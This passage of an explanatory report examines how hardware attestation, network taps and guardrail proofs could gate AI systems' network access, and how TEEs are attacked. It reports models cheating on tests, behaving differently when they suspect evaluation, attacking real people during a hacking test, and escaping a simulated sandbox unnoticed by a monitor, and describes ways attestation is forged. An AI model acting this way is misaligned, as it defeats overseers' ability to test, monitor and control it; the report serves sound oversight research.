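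The main source of evidence is a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed design for one. A data centre could hide messages in the timing of network packets or in the arbitrary numbers in their headers, so the device adjusts the timing and replaces the numbers with random ones that neither side controls. It then hashes the packets' contents.

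Suppose a customer asks a model in a monitored data centre to summarise a contract. In Cankaya's system, the request would go through these steps:

1. The request enters through a tapped cable and the summary leaves the same way. The tap sees only a stream of bytes, mixed with other customers' traffic.
2. The tap sends hashes of the traffic to the verifier, here a foreign government. A splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends.
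3. The operator computes the same hashes to confirm that the tap has revealed nothing else. It keeps the original traffic, with a note of which hashes cover this request.
4. Later, the verifier happens to choose those hashes for an audit.
5. The operator supplies the original traffic and details of the model to an isolated audit facility inside the data centre. The facility has at least three small clusters. The operator trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last.
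6. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes and runs the request again. It also checks whether the model is on an approved list and whether the summary shows a forbidden use.
7. If the clusters agree, a short result leaves over a link that both sides can observe.

The repeated run must produce exactly the same answer. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The operator therefore has to record whatever affects the order, including how many requests the accelerator handled together.

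If the operator can't produce traffic that matches the hashes, it fails the audit. But if the repeated run gives a different answer, the cause could be cheating or a technical fault. Cankaya wants the two sides to agree in advance on how to investigate, but doesn't specify a procedure.

The customer will have received the summary long before any audit, so the system can detect a violation but can't prevent it. Detection works well against large-scale cheating. If a fraction p of requests break the rules, the chance that n random checks find at least one is:

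1 − (1 − p)^n

If 3,000 checks find nothing, the verifier can be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of requests broke the rules, assuming that a check never misses a violation. This holds however many requests there are. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 accelerators answers 17 billion requests a day, and 0.1% of that is 17 million. The chance that a day's 3,000 checks include one particular request is about 1 in 5.7 million. Checks like these could deter a government from secretly running a large AI programme, but they give little protection against a model that could do serious harm in a single session.

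### What a safety gate would still need

Neither design includes a test of whether a model is safe. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues explicitly leave open which workloads to allow, though they suggest that a model might join the approved list by passing standard evaluations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, also treats the choice of effective rules as a separate problem.

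With such a list, flexHEG's permission procedure could become a safety gate. The interlock would hash the model's parameters as they entered the accelerator and include the hash in its request. The authority would refuse permission if the hash wasn't on the list. The hash wouldn't reflect changes made after loading, so the guarantee processor would have to detect further training or hash the parameters again.

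The gate would also have to control the network that leads to the internet. Large data centres usually have a separate network between accelerators, and flexHEG's procedure is for traffic on that one. An ordinary website has no guarantee processor, so it couldn't take part in the key exchange. One solution would be an internet gateway with its own guarantee processor. The gateway would accept traffic only from approved models and forward it only to permitted addresses.

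Adapting Cankaya's system would be harder. The device that rewrites packet headers could block traffic, since every packet passes through it, but it can't identify which model produced the traffic. The verifier could make each day's connection depend on the previous day's audit, but a dangerous model would have a day online before its first audit.

### Cost and readiness

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a major independent project to develop flexHEG would cost $10 million to $100 million. It would have four parts:

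| Part | Estimated work |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 person-years |
| Guarantee processor | 2–4 person-years to assess existing options and 10–40 to design a new one |
| A reliable log of the accelerators' computations | About 24 person-years |
| Automatic checks of the log against the rules | 4 person-years for basic rules and at least 10 for more sophisticated ones |

If the result fitted easily into existing data centres, deployment could follow within two to four years. Building flexHEG into the accelerators themselves would take longer. Petrie and Aarne estimate that changing all the leading designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for the most advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years.

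They wanted large-scale deployment by 2027. The prototype they mention measures an accelerator's power use, which can help show what the chip is doing but can't stop it. Their rough guess is that an extra cost of 1–2% is acceptable normally, and 5% if regulations require it.

Cankaya wants a system that can be deployed in weeks or months and adds less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, to the cost of the hardware. Nobody has built such a system. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues expect a demonstration version of their tap to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The closest existing device for cleaning packet headers is a reprogrammed network switch, but a treaty would probably need a purpose-built circuit.

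Physical tampering is the hardest problem for flexHEG. Petrie and Aarne don't know what it would cost per device to defeat the best current enclosures, but they think states can probably do it. Stealing a model may require opening only one enclosure, while evading licences on a large scale could require opening thousands. Repairs create further opportunities for tampering. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 accelerators, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

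Cankaya relies mainly on guards, cameras and inspections instead of sealed chips. The operator might still send data out of the building by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya considers it much more practical to keep such leaks below kilobits per second than to eliminate them. At one kilobit per second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to leak out, but a page of text would take about 16 seconds. That rate may be acceptable for a treaty on computing power, but it could be far too high for a gate meant to contain a dangerous model.

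Both approaches also have to work with accelerators from several manufacturers, including the many already in use. An interlock on the network card depends little on which accelerator is behind it, and operators could add taps to existing data centres, but firmware changes usually need the manufacturer's signature. Baker and colleagues warn that data centres may have to replace chips with weak security if verification relies on features inside the chips. They expect states could get around both built-in checks and external monitors until research advances substantially. They also suggest using whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies.

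### Chip tracking in Congress

The US Congress is considering a narrower requirement, meant to stop companies from smuggling AI chips to China. A March 2026 version of the bill, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the government a year to require a way of checking whether exported chips have gone somewhere forbidden. Periodic inspections would be one option.

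A server in a known place could also check a chip's location by timing its reply to a message. Nothing travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means that the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated this kind of check on Nvidia H100s. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster says that Nvidia staff privately told him the company could meet them, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

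On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) wrote in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote on it that week. The bill takes some of its language from the Chip Security Act, according to *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions amid* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

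A chip in a permitted country would pass a location check whatever model it was running. If regulators chose to check location by timing chips' replies, though, each chip would need a secure way to identify itself to a distant server. FlexHEG would need the same ability when a chip requested permission to connect.

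## What can be verified about an AI system's safety?

Since the designs described so far don't include a test of whether a model is safe, whoever sets a gate's policy has to decide what evidence to accept. A gate could require any of four things, listed here from the easiest to verify to the hardest:

1. An approved model is running.
2. A particular guardrail ran. A guardrail is a program that screens an AI system's inputs, outputs or tool calls.
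3. The model passed a particular test.
4. The system will behave safely once it is connected.

The first three are facts about the present or the past that trusted hardware can record as they happen, while the fourth is a prediction.

A hash of the model's file can show that a system meets the first requirement, within the limits described earlier. A system can meet a harder requirement without meeting the easier ones. In the experiment described next, hardware attestation covered the software that applied a guardrail, but the agent's model ran elsewhere and nobody measured it.

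### Proof that a guardrail ran

People who use somebody else's agent over the internet usually have only the developer's word that it has a guardrail. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, use a TEE to provide evidence without making the developer publish the agent. The process has four steps:

1. The developer puts an open-source guardrail inside a wrapper, a program whose code is also public, and starts the wrapper in a TEE. The TEE records the wrapper's hash.
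2. The wrapper then loads the private agent. All the agent's inputs, outputs and tool calls pass through the wrapper, which applies the guardrail.
3. When the agent answers a question, the TEE signs a report containing the wrapper's hash and a hash of the question and answer.
4. The user checks the signature, compares the first hash with one computed from the public code, and compares the second with the conversation.

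Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, the agent used in the Airlock experiments, on Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of a TEE. They tried two guardrails, Llama Guard 3, a language model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe, and Loki, which picks out the factual claims in an answer and checks them by searching the web.

To simulate tampering, the researchers changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the signed report in 100, and the agent's answer in another 100. Verification caught every change. Hashes and signatures are designed to catch such changes, so the result shows that the prototype's checks work, but not how well the TEE would resist an attack.

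The guardrails and the agent ran 25% to 38% slower inside the TEE. Llama Guard's check took 0.55 seconds instead of 0.42, and Loki's took 20.4 seconds instead of 16.0, so the choice of guardrail affected the wait far more than the proof did. Producing the signed report added about 0.1 seconds, and checking it took 5 milliseconds.

The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run OpenClaw. The difference is about $130 a month, most of it for the extra memory the enclave needs. A business might accept this, but a hobbyist might not.

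In the prototype, both Llama Guard and the agent's own model, GPT-5.1, ran on outside services. The report shows that the approved wrapper controlled the calls to those services, but it can't show which model produced the replies, so the user has to trust the companies that run them. In a demonstration on the messaging service Telegram, the signed data also left out the user's question, so the proof covered an answer such as "No" but not what the user had asked. A gate should require the signed data to include both the question and the answer.

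### How many unsafe messages pass?

A guardrail can run correctly and still mislabel a message. Jin and colleagues measured accuracy in two ways, recall and precision. Recall is the share of unsafe messages that the guardrail labels unsafe, and precision is the share of messages labelled unsafe that actually are. The same definitions apply to the other labels.

| Guardrail | Label | Precision | Recall |
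|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Unsafe | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Loki | Non-factual | 0.71 | 0.81 |
| Loki | Factual | 0.74 | 0.61 |

Suppose 1,000 unsafe messages reach Llama Guard. At a recall of 0.54, it stops about 540 and lets about 460 through. Each of the 460 can carry a valid attestation, because the guardrail did run. At a precision of 0.59, it also stops about 375 harmless messages. A stricter setting would stop more unsafe messages but usually block more harmless ones too.

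These rates come from a set of test messages, and a hostile developer could evade the guardrail at a much higher rate. The guardrail's code must be public for the proof to work, so the developer can study it and look for harmful answers that it accepts. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting a valid proof. They warn against interpreting or advertising the system as "proof of safety".

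They also point out that the measurement does not cover the private agent. If the agent can run its own code inside the enclave, it might exploit a flaw in the wrapper and avoid the guardrail. One remedy is to let the developer supply only written instructions. They advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that the research community considers best practice. A network gate's safety specification should therefore list the acceptable guardrails and their required accuracy, since a valid proof could otherwise describe a guardrail that stops almost nothing.

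### Proof that a model passed a test

A company that wants to know whether a model passed a safety test usually has to trust whoever ran the test. The developer may not want to hand over the model, and the auditor may not want to reveal the questions, because the developer could train the model to answer them. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes putting both the model and the questions in a trusted execution environment (TEE).

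The developer and the auditor first check that the TEE is running the agreed software. The developer then sends the TEE the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test program and questions. Neither can read what the other sent. The TEE runs the test, computes a score, signs a report that ties the score to the hashes of the model, the program and the questions, and publishes the report in a public log. When somebody uses the model in another TEE, that TEE confirms that the model's hash matches the one in the log. It can sign each answer together with the score, so the user knows that the answer came from the tested model.

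The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta whose parameters anyone can download, in an Amazon enclave. To save memory, the researchers compressed each parameter to four bits. They gave the model 500 prompts from each of three tests: multiple-choice questions on many subjects, summaries, and conversations that might provoke toxic answers. Only the last is mainly about safety. The model gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases inside the enclave, and an uncompressed copy on a graphics processor did so in 2.6%.

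Amazon's enclave couldn't use a graphics processor, so the test ran at only 1.84 tokens, or word fragments, per second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. A test with 500 answers of 200 tokens each would take about 15 hours and cost $5.80 in the enclave, compared with about 8 minutes and 12 cents on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues say the enclave costs 21.7 times as much, but by their own prices, that is the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, and the ratio with the enclave is about 48. They expect hardware that protects graphics processors to reduce the ratio to as little as five.

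The design also lets a developer test a compressed model and deploy the full one, with a signed report that the first came from the second, but that report doesn't establish that the two behave alike. In the multiple-choice test, the compressed model scored 51.4% and the full one 58.9%, though the researchers also ran them differently in some other ways. If compression also changes safety, the gate would admit a model whose safety nobody had tested. The straightforward remedy is to test the version that will run.

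### Attesting how a model was made

A verifier may have only the developer's word for some facts, such as the name of an agent's training dataset. A method called property attestation can replace some of these claims with measurements. The hardware reports that a given operation, such as training, a test, or a single answer in a conversation, produced a given output from given inputs. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to language models, using a processor with Intel TDX and an Nvidia H100.

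Signed reports can form a chain. One might show that a program removed certain records from a dataset, a second that training on the cleaned dataset produced a model, and a third that this model gave a particular answer. A verifier could then check the whole history without seeing the data or the model.

Large datasets complicate the measurement. They may not fit in the protected memory, so they stay on a disk that the machine's owner controls, and training reads the records in random order. If the TEE hashed the dataset once at the start, the owner could change it afterwards. PAL\*M therefore measures each record as the program reads it. The rule for extending a TPM register wouldn't work here, because its result depends on the order. PAL\*M uses a multiset hash, which turns every record into a number and multiplies the numbers together:

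MSH = h(record 1) × h(record 2) × … × h(record n), reduced modulo a large prime

As a toy example, let three records have the hashes 3, 5 and 7, and let the prime be 11. The product of the hashes is 105, and dividing it by 11 leaves a remainder of 6, whatever order the records are in. If someone changes the second record and its hash becomes 4, the product is 84 and the remainder is 7. PAL\*M also attaches each record's position before hashing it, so the owner can't supply one record when the program asks for another.

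Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned, tested and queried three models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters. For training from scratch, they used a 2019 model, GPT-2, in a version with only 124 million parameters. They report that PAL\*M adds less than 11% overhead to common operations. The overhead was much higher when data was read from disk. Calculating statistics about a large collection of books took 577 minutes instead of 332, or 74% longer. The paper gives this as 42.5% because it divides the extra time by the new total. With the whole dataset in protected memory, the extra time was negligible.

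For small models, this kind of evidence is practical to produce. Developers of the largest models would have to produce it across thousands of accelerators, which these experiments didn't attempt. A verifier also has to know which training histories are safe. Signed reports that cover all of a model's training can prove that it never saw a certain dataset, but they can't prove that it didn't learn the same dangerous skill from other data.

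### Why passing a test is weak evidence

Attestation can show that a test result is authentic, but the result covers only the situations in the test. Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to 500 prompts chosen at random from ordinary use. By the formula for random checks in the last section, the verifier can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most 0.6% of such prompts. For an agent that handles 10,000 requests a day, that could mean up to 60 failures a day. On a network, some requests will also come from people deliberately looking for prompts that make the model fail, and random sampling can't be used to put a limit on how often they will succeed.

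The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests new models before their release, says in an account of its sabotage tests that it tries only a limited number of scenarios. Models can also get good scores by cheating. AISI uses a monitor to look for cheating in its capability tests, but treats the number of cases found as a minimum because the monitor may miss some.

A more serious problem is evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Babcock and colleagues predicted in 2016 that this would make tests misleading, and it now affects the strongest models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that, in tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases.

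A model could suspect a test and still act as it otherwise would, so that figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases. It could also suspect a test during real work, in which case its suspicion wouldn't separate tests from use. The danger is a model that can tell the two apart and behaves better in tests. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of tests but only 5% of real sessions. It never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and it misbehaves in 10% of the other sessions. Testers would then see misbehaviour in 0.4% of sessions, while users would see it in 9.5%, about 24 times as often.

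There is some evidence that a model may cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) put two Anthropic models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line made little difference to the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. A safety check that allowed cheating in at most 10% of runs would have passed Fable 5.2 only when the line was included. The work took a few days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task that was not designed to tempt it.

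A model can also behave worse when it believes it is being tested. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied a model that attacked real people during a test of hacking skills. In simulated repeats, it often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated.

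Since the effect can go in either direction, testers can't add a fixed safety margin to their results. They would have to measure how each model changes when it suspects a test. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, argues that Anthropic hasn't done this adequately. The company examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, and in 43% of the transcripts a judge model connected awareness of a test to a choice Mythos 5.2 made. For three earlier models, the figure was 32% to 36%. cheema says Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

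Outside testers have concluded that their tests reveal little about some models. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had early access to Claude Opus 4.6. According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, the model was so often aware of being tested that Apollo didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

### An outside opinion on a developer's case

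A developer can combine tests with other evidence, such as how it trained the model, how earlier models behaved and what its monitors have found. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) does this for the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. Two of its eight main claims are that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, and that severe misalignment which Anthropic has failed to detect is very unlikely to affect a model's behaviour generally. The report concludes that the risk is low. One limitation it lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

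METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than on Anthropic's training or safeguards preventing one. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

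The review by Jurkovic and colleagues was fairly lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the company's own review.

The reason a model passes or fails a gate matters as much as the result. If a model is safe because its training gave it good aims, an authority might reasonably expect a similar successor to be safe too, but if it is safe because it lacks some ability, the authority has to reassess safety for every more capable model. A mathematical proof of behaviour would avoid this uncertainty, but nobody can yet produce one for a large language model. Whether a model meets the fourth requirement on the list therefore remains a matter of judgement, even for a developer with full access to its own model.

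### Tested offline, used online

A network gate makes an AI system's safety harder to judge because the check has to happen before the system connects. If the testers keep the system offline, as a strict gate would require, they never observe it under the conditions it will meet online.

Offline and online conditions differ in ways that affect an AI system's behaviour. A coding agent tested offline reads files that the testers chose, but once connected it reads pages that strangers wrote, some of which contain hidden instructions. It can also meet other agents, download new tools and find real passwords. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model which seems cooperative in tests might accumulate credentials and resist shutdown once in use. An offline test can supply fake credentials, but a capable model may realise that they are fake.

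Testers can build a simulated internet, and a better simulation gives better evidence. But the simulation contains only the sites, people and attacks that its designers thought of, and the real network will contain others. The more a test relies on the model mistaking the simulation for reality, the weaker its evidence about a model that usually suspects it is being tested. A check that decides only whether a model may run doesn't always have this problem, because a model used on a machine that stays offline can run under nearly the same conditions as in the test.

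### Staged access

One reply is that the company could grant access in stages. It could first give the coding agent simulated services, then let it read from the real code repository, and later let it write there and contact one outside site. At each stage, software would monitor the agent, and people would review the records before allowing more access. Guillotine's isolation levels and Airlock's lists of approved destinations already provide ways to widen or narrow access.

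Connecting a system to the network in stages is the best available approach because it produces the missing evidence while limiting what can go wrong. Each stage resembles the next more closely than an offline test resembles the open internet. But the first live stage is still an experiment on a real network, so this approach gives up the idea that a system proves its safety before it connects at all.

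That experiment may harm other people. AISI used to give models live internet access in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations (a later section covers the incident). AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, about two months after it reported the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made before resuming, including tighter control of internet access and monitoring during each run.

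Monitoring also takes a lot of work. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Anthropic's search of about 481 million transcripts for signs of unintended internet access. A first scan left 9.2 million for Claude to review. People can read only a tiny fraction of that many transcripts, so in practice one AI system has to monitor another.

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques as poorly understood, and Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening. In one of AISI's experiments, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45%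 of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

The model refused to try to escape in 64% of runs and escaped unnoticed in about 16%. AISI had turned off the model's usual safeguards. The monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehaviour that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning.

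An unreliable monitor makes each stage longer. The formula for random checks implies that a company with a perfect monitor would need about 30,000 sessions without an alarm to be 95% confident that serious misbehaviour occurs in at most 1 session in 10,000. If the monitor caught only half of the cases, the company would need about 60,000 sessions, which would take 300 days instead of 150 at 200 sessions a day. By then the developer would probably have released a new model, and the company would have to decide how much of the old evidence still applied.

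The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way at every stage. A model could behave well in order to get wider access, and then stop. If it behaves well only when it expects to be monitored, the company has to keep paying for monitoring after the last stage. That may be acceptable for an office agent whose mistakes people can notice and reverse. Staged access is much less suitable for the models that Guillotine is meant to contain, because a single failure during an early stage could be the catastrophe that the gate was supposed to prevent.

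## How can attestation say yes when it should say no?

A company that widens an agent's access in stages needs to know that the agent online today is the one it reviewed yesterday. Attestation is meant to confirm this with a signed report, which the verifier checks against approved values. But the verifier can follow every step correctly and still admit the wrong system, because it relies on things it can't observe, such as the inside of a chip or what has happened since the last check.

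### Chips in the owner's hands

A TEE encrypts its memory so someone who controls the rest of the machine can't read it. Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, three attacks published in 2025, defeat this protection. Each requires someone to open the machine and fit a small circuit board between the processor and its memory.

The equipment for these attacks is cheap. Researchers at KU Leuven and in Birmingham developed Battering RAM, which KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. SecurityWeek puts the cost of WireTap at less than $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the researchers extracted an attestation key within 45 minutes. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) also spent less than $1,000, using second-hand equipment. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000.

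| Attack | Products affected | Type of memory | Effect on attestation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Can expose SGX attestation keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Researchers extracted SGX attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5, used in newer servers | Researchers forged SGX and TDX reports |

All three exploit the fact that, on these server processors, the same data stored at the same address always has the same encrypted form. Someone who can watch or alter the memory traffic can therefore get around the encryption. Intel's older SGX processors for personal computers had stronger protection, but Chuang and colleagues say Intel dropped it in the server version to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

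In TEE.fail, researchers extracted a key from a fully updated Intel machine and could then sign a report describing any software on any computer. They also presented an Nvidia attestation from a different computer as if it came from theirs, which let them run a language-model application without any protection while it passed Nvidia's check. On AMD processors, they extracted a secret key from software inside a protected virtual machine, but not the key that signs AMD's reports.

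Both chip makers consider such attacks outside the protection they promise. Intel (2025) declined to list WireTap or Battering RAM in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and it kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it had no plans to provide a fix.

That position is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the company guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff attacked their data. But in a network gate, the machine's owner may be the person trying to get an unapproved model online. The owner can open the case in private and take as long as necessary. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel (Schneier on Security, *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, 2025), and the owner already has that.

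The dispute over BuilderNet, a system that assembles blocks of transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, raises the same issue. Chuang and colleagues showed how a dishonest operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit from them. Flashbots, which develops BuilderNet, replied that the researchers had attacked a laboratory copy and that the attacks did not go beyond BuilderNet's existing threat model. These attacks may not matter much if a gate relies on the operator to protect the machine, but then attestation can't serve as an independent check on the operator.

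### Proving who holds the machine

The lasting remedy is better memory encryption, which needs new chips. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it couldn't fix existing chips with an update. An optional integrity mode on some recent Intel processors adds protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but doesn't prevent the kind of observation used in TEE.fail.

A verifier can also check where a machine is and who controls it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, proposes that an organisation sign a certificate for each of its processors that includes the processor's unique identifier. The verifier checks the attestation report as usual, then confirms that the identifier in the report or the chip maker's certificate matches the one the organisation signed. An attacker who extracts a key from a machine at home can't use it to impersonate a machine in the organisation's data centre, because the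 chip maker's certificate links the key to the wrong processor. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds.

Sakurai assumes that the organisation is honest and keeps attackers away from its machines. This would suit a company that accepts agents only from a few trusted cloud providers, but it wouldn't help a regulator check an AI developer's own data centre, because the developer would be vouching for itself.

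The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which Sakurai describes as a costlier alternative, comes closer to what a regulator would need. Several independent organisations keep a shared register of processors and their locations. Adding a machine requires measures such as a visit by members, followed by a majority vote. But a visit shows only where the machine was that day. Detecting later tampering would still require guards, inspections or the sealed enclosures proposed for AI chips.

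### Forgery without opening the case

Two findings from 2026 show that physical security isn't always enough. In the first, Shen and Qin (*Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, 2026) used software alone to extract the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed these processors so that a flaw in old firmware wouldn't endanger newer versions. In simplified form, the processor starts with a root secret, s₂₅₅, and calculates a chain of further secrets by repeated hashing:

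sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 20 receives s₂₀, from which it can calculate s₁₉ and the secrets for all earlier versions. It can't calculate s₂₁, because nobody can in practice reverse a sound hash function. An attacker who takes over version 20 therefore can't sign a report claiming to be version 21. But anyone with the root secret can calculate every secret in the chain and sign as any version, including ones AMD hasn't released yet.

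Updating the firmware can't restore trust in a processor whose root secret has leaked. A verifier would have to reject that processor, but it can't identify which processors' secrets have leaked. The cautious policy is to refuse the whole generation or accept only machines with trusted owners. The attack requires complete control of the host, including its firmware, so a machine's owner is again best placed to carry it out.

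*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026) shows how an attacker can forge SEV-SNP reports by changing how a processor is set up. The motherboard maker's start-up firmware configures part of the processor. AMD doesn't trust this firmware and relies on a separate security processor to detect unsafe settings, but the security processor missed some of them. The researchers told AMD in August 2025 and proposed two fixes.

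Such failures can be repaired only if verifiers learn about them. When someone discovers that a key has been stolen, the chip maker has to revoke its certificate, and verifiers have to fetch the new revocation list. Sakurai notes that this can take time, and so lets the organisation that owns a machine withdraw its own certificate immediately. This helps when an outsider steals the key, but an owner who stole it has no reason to report the theft.

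### Mistakes in the approved list

Even with an accurate report, a verifier can approve an unsafe system if it compares the report with the wrong values. Suppose the company finds a serious flaw in version 4.1 of its coding agent and approves version 4.2, but forgets to remove 4.1 from the list of approved versions. A laptop with the old version still passes. The error is worse if an attacker alters version 4.2 before the company calculates its hash, because every altered copy then passes and a clean copy fails.

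An expiry date on each reference value would limit the first mistake. Sokolov intended the verdict "Expired" to also cover out-of-date reference values and signing keys, but didn't test either case. To reduce the second risk, two teams could build the program separately from the same source code and compare the hashes. This works only if the build process always produces identical files, and the comparison wouldn't reveal malicious code in the source.

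A policy can also omit a check on part of the report. A TEE's report usually shows whether the TEE is in debug mode, which can let the host inspect the protected memory. A verifier that checks the program's hash but not this field could approve the right program running in an environment that doesn't protect it.

### A genuine report for the wrong connection

An infected laptop may present a clean laptop's report as its own, so the check has to tie the report to the connection. In 2026, researchers showed that several ways of doing this that seem sensible fail.

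Attestation can approve the wrong server when a protocol omits the usual certificate. Sardar and colleagues found that a connection using such a protocol can be diverted to any server that runs the same software in a TEE. They warn that a single compromised TEE anywhere in the world could therefore endanger every such connection.

Tying attestation evidence to a particular machine greatly reduces the risk from leaked keys. Suppose a verifier accepts any of a million processors, and each independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of having leaked its key. The chance that at least one has leaked is over 99.99%. If the verifier accepts only 500 named processors, the chance is about 0.5%.

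The other failure is a relay, in which an attacker sits between the client and the genuine machine. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that the client may not notice an attacker who reads the request, passes it to the genuine service and returns the correct answer, because the service still works normally.

Mihalcea cites a vulnerability of this kind in Cocos AI, a system for running AI in protected virtual machines. According to the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the system tied the attestation report to a temporary key used in the handshake, but not to the encrypted channel that followed. An attacker who obtained that key could present the genuine machine's report as their own. A redesign in version 0.7.0 did not fix the weakness, and no patch was available when the database published the entry in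 March 2026.

Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, tested seven ways of tying a report to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They found that all seven, including those that combined the server's public key with a nonce from the client, were insecure against an attacker who can obtain the server's temporary key.

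The researchers recommend attestation after the handshake, when both sides have calculated the secret keys that will encrypt their data. The report can then include a value derived from those shared secrets, which differ between the attacker's two connections. Privasys, one of the affected vendors, switched to this approach in September 2026. The researchers found that systems from Meta and Edgeless Systems were still vulnerable that month.

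How serious this is depends on how easily the temporary key can leak. Sakurai argues that a well-designed protocol fails only if a key leaks from the TEE, and sets aside every cause except physical attack. On that view, proof that the machine is in a trusted data centre is enough. Sardar and colleagues list other causes, including software faults and predictable random numbers. For example, some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. The Sardar group's assumption is safer for a gate, since software in a guarded building can still generate a weak key.

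The claim that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing is less convincing. It relies on comparing severity scores, and the relay vulnerability scores 7.5 out of 10 while WireTap and TEE.fail have no score. But those two attacks have no score because the chip makers declared them out of scope, so the lack of a score doesn't indicate how much harm they could do.

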